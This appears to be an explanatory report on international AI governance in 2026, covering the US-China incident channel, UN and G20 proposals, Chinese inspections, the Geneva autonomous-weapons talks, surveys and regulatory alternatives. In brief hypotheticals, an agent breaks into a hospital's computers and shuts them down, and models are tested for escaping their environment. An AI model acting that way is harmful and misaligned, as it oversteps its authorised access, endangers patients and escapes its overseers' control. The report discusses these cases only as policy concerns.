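The White House and the Chinese government announced their AI agreement in late September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. Both governments promised talks about the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The main difference between the statements is that the Americans call the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI.

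A hotline is useless if neither government knows that an accident has happened. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that each country would first have to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. Clayton's decision about mandatory reports therefore affects China as well as the United States.

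Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, expects the channel to cover incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm. Suppose the imaginary company Tamarack is testing an agent in Texas, and the agent breaks into a Shanghai hospital's computers and shuts them down. Chinese officials might mistake this for an American attack. They could learn from a quick call that it was an accident and how to stop the agent, but they would have to believe the caller.

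On 10 November, Bessent said the two governments also expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This is fairly close to what Guterres asked for in Barbados. The Trump administration seems willing to discuss these subjects with its main rival but not to let the UN organise the discussion. It may prefer two-government talks partly because it can't be outvoted in them and can end them more easily.

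Trump doesn't want much deeper cooperation. "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," he said after the September summit, and he put the American lead at a year or more, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the two countries may not be able to agree to much more than they did at the summit. He told a panel that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives both sides a reason to be careful about what they reveal.

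The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards on television that they had agreed humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI should not take major military actions on its own. China's state news agency reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It would be hard to hold either government to an understanding that the two sides describe differently.

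### Would China let inspectors in?

China does support the UN, but with conditions. The Irish Times' *A global scheme for AI* reports that the framework China's ambassador, Fu Cong, proposed in September would be "consensus-based". China could therefore block any decision it disliked, so it gives up little by taking this position.

Xi has also promoted his own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. At the 2025 Pacific Rim summit he argued that it could set governance rules and make AI a "public good for the international community". Chinese officials have suggested basing it in Shanghai, according to Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. In July 2026 Xi offered to help developing countries build their AI capabilities, and he later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of large emerging economies. The Daily Jagran describes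 this as an alternative to expensive Western systems. The offer may attract countries that can't afford American models, but it includes no way to check whether a Chinese developer has trained something dangerous.

China has accepted foreign inspectors before. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and admits inspectors to its chemical plants. It also lets the IAEA inspect some civilian nuclear facilities that it volunteers.

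A dispute about accounting may be more revealing. American law requires regulators to inspect the auditors of every company that sells shares in New York, but for more than a decade China blocked inspections of auditors on its territory, partly to protect state secrets. In 2020 Congress threatened to expel Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if China kept blocking them. China gave way in August 2022. American inspectors spent about nine weeks in Hong Kong examining two audit firms' work, and in December their agency said it had received complete access. Evidently Beijing can let foreigners read sensitive company files when its companies stand to lose a great deal and the inspectors work somewhere it accepts.

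Other cases are less encouraging. In 2021 China rejected a World Health Organization plan for a second study of the origins of Covid-19, including audits of laboratories in Wuhan. It has also refused to join American and Russian talks on nuclear arms limits, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. If the Chinese government thinks it is behind in AI, it could make the same argument against a limit on training.

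Counting chips is usually the easiest form of inspection to accept, but it would be awkward in China. Washington restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, so an international register might expose smuggled chips and help American officials find the smugglers. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department also restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) cites experts who said the rule closed a loophole that had given China access to billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the rule.

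On this record, Beijing might accept visits to declared data centres if American ones received the same visits and China got better access to chips. It seems very unlikely to let foreigners read its developers' code while American export controls remain. Congress is moving to tighten those controls, although loosening them would be the concession most likely to change Beijing's mind.

### What happened when countries tried to agree on autonomous weapons

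In November 2026 governments met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack a target without a person approving the strike. Governments had already discussed the subject for more than a decade, so the talks are a useful test of what the UN system can agree on when military powers object.

The meeting took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member countries that already restricts landmines and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that an expert group had agreed on the elements of a possible new instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting formal negotiations. Campaigners thought these could be finished in a year, according to Human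 Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

Around 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention decides by consensus, so a single country could have blocked the plan. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not even accept the word "negotiate". After five days, the conference agreed early on 21 November to spend two more years on a possible accord. Campaigners blamed Russia most for the obstruction but also accused the United States of blocking stronger language, according to the Associated Press account published by WFTV as *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

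The experts may now draft an instrument and recommend whether to make it binding, and the UN's disarmament chief said a treaty was still possible (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)). But Guterres had wanted governments to finish a treaty by the end of 2026.

A month earlier, 163 states had supported a General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The large majority won in the Assembly, where the vote was not binding, but failed in the forum where the military powers might have joined a binding agreement. A UN proposal to license AI models would face the same problem.

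The majority could instead negotiate its own treaty, as a group of countries did on landmines in the 1990s. After consensus talks produced only weak rules, they negotiated a complete ban outside the convention and opened it for signature in 1997. The United States never joined. It still used very few mines for many years, but it supplied some to Ukraine in 2024. A similar treaty on AI might make some behaviour less acceptable, but it would not stop Tamarack from training a model in Texas.

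The comparison with weapons may be too pessimistic about modest proposals. Armies saw the Geneva plan as a threat to weapons they wanted, but they would lose nothing from a shared test of whether a model can escape from its sealed computer. The comparison may also be too optimistic about UN control. The experts in Geneva had at least agreed on what an instrument might contain, while no government has published the text of a treaty that would give a UN body power over AI companies.

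Some governments that ask for AI safety rules may also be reluctant to bind their own forces. Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026), a newsletter, relays a claim by two EU diplomats that Britain, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye resisted binding weapons rules too. The claim is third-hand, but if it is right, Türkiye did so two months after signing the Norwegian and Finnish call for an institution on frontier AI.

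### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain hopes to avoid some of these difficulties by working through the G20, which it leads in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced this plan at the General Assembly in September, according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). On 30 November he gave a committee of MPs more details of a proposed "Manchester Compact".

The compact would have four principles. People should be able to see when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how companies manage those risks. The fourth, that AI should benefit the public, is too broad to test. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promises that the AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in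 Miami in December.

These are steps 2 and 3 on the scale, with a form of step 4 if the independent experts get a right of access. The compact does not call for a UN body or a licence. A G20 agreement is normally a political promise, so each country would have to write its own rules.

That method has worked for banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, G20 leaders backed common rules on how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators put them into effect, though at different speeds and with some exceptions. But the regulators already had legal power over banks, and governments had just spent heavily to rescue them. Most governments, including Britain's, have no comparable power over AI developers. Britain plans to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law (Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026)), so Burnham would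 be asking other countries to promise independent checks that British law doesn't yet require.

The timetable is also slow. Burnham wants agreement at the Manchester summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026). Yet he told MPs that waiting until then to agree on safeguards would be too late, according to the Greek news site Enikos's summary of a Politico report. Politico's sources described a two-stage plan. Countries would start with standards that AI companies could largely supervise themselves, then seek a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist. One MP from Burnham's own party complained that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted.

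The G20 can act without the United States. In November 2025 the American government boycotted the Johannesburg summit, and the other leaders issued a declaration anyway. But a compact adopted that way would leave out the government with direct legal power over most frontier developers.

### Does the public want it?

People in many countries say they want international rules on AI. The University of Melbourne and KPMG, an accounting firm, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About 70% thought AI needed regulation. When asked which kinds they expected, 76% chose international laws and regulation, and slightly fewer chose regulation by their national government.

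In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed at all, or not until it is proven safe and controllable. The Future of Life Institute, which commissioned the survey, campaigns for limits on AI, so its choice of questions should be treated with some caution. The result also concerns how strict the rules should be, not who should make them, and a respondent could want very strict rules from Congress and none from the UN.

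In the first half of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. A median of 55% trusted their own government, 53% the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. Among Americans, 44% trusted their own government and 47% did not. Pew did not offer the UN as an option. In a separate question that year, a little over half of Americans had a favourable view of the UN, with Democrats much more positive than Republicans.

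None of these surveys asked whether the UN should control AI companies. Not everyone who likes "international laws" should be counted as a supporter, because some may be imagining a treaty that their own government would enforce. A better question would specify the power and the body that holds it, such as "Should a UN agency be able to stop an American company from releasing a model that fails a safety test?" Support would probably fall once people were told that other countries could outvote theirs.

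### What are the alternatives?

Governments that want more than voluntary promises but can't get a UN authority have several options. They differ mainly in whom they bind and who can enforce them.

| Arrangement | Whom does it bind? | Who enforces it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led group | Members, as far as they agree | Mostly Washington, through export controls and its own law | China may stay out, and other members depend on American goodwill |
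| National testing institutes | Nobody, unless national law requires tests | Nobody | Developers or their governments can withhold models |
| G20 standards | Governments, politically | Each government at home | Any member can ignore them |
| European Union law | Companies that offer models in the EU | The European Commission | Little reach over models used only inside a developer |
| US–China channel | The two governments, politically | Neither can compel the other | Other countries have no access |

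The United States already leads Pax Silica, a group that tries to make Western supplies of chips and AI less dependent on China. Its members include Japan and South Korea. Pax Silica isn't a safety body, but its members control important parts of the chip supply, which could help them enforce safety rules if they ever agreed on some. Washington would find this kind of group the easiest to join because the United States would keep the leading role. Fu Cong has criticised such groups as "exclusive small circles" that force countries to pick sides, so China would probably stay out of a safety agreement built on Pax Silica.

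National testing institutes already exist, so their staff can compare methods without waiting for a treaty. Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and others have worked together in an international network since 2024, and Burnham has offered the British institute's expertise to other countries. However, that institute's early access to American models depends on the American government as well as the companies. The Trump administration lifted its block in October, CNA reported, but the institute gained no right that would prevent another one.

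The European Union has more power over American AI companies today than any other foreign authority. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Tamarack would come under these duties if it trained its planned model slightly longer. It would then have to test the model for serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

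These powers include inspection and something close to licensing, though the Act doesn't require permission before every release. If Tamarack left the European market, the Commission would lose most of its power over it. The American government could also put pressure on Brussels, and Trump has already threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thinks discriminate against American companies.

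Governments could combine several of these arrangements. The testing institutes could write a common test for whether a model can break out of its environment, the G20 could endorse it, and the European Union could require it for models sold there. The United States could adopt the same test without accepting any foreign authority, and warn China if a model that had passed it escaped. Sierra Leone, which belongs to neither the G20 nor the European Union and has no hotline to the United States, would still have no guarantee of a warning.
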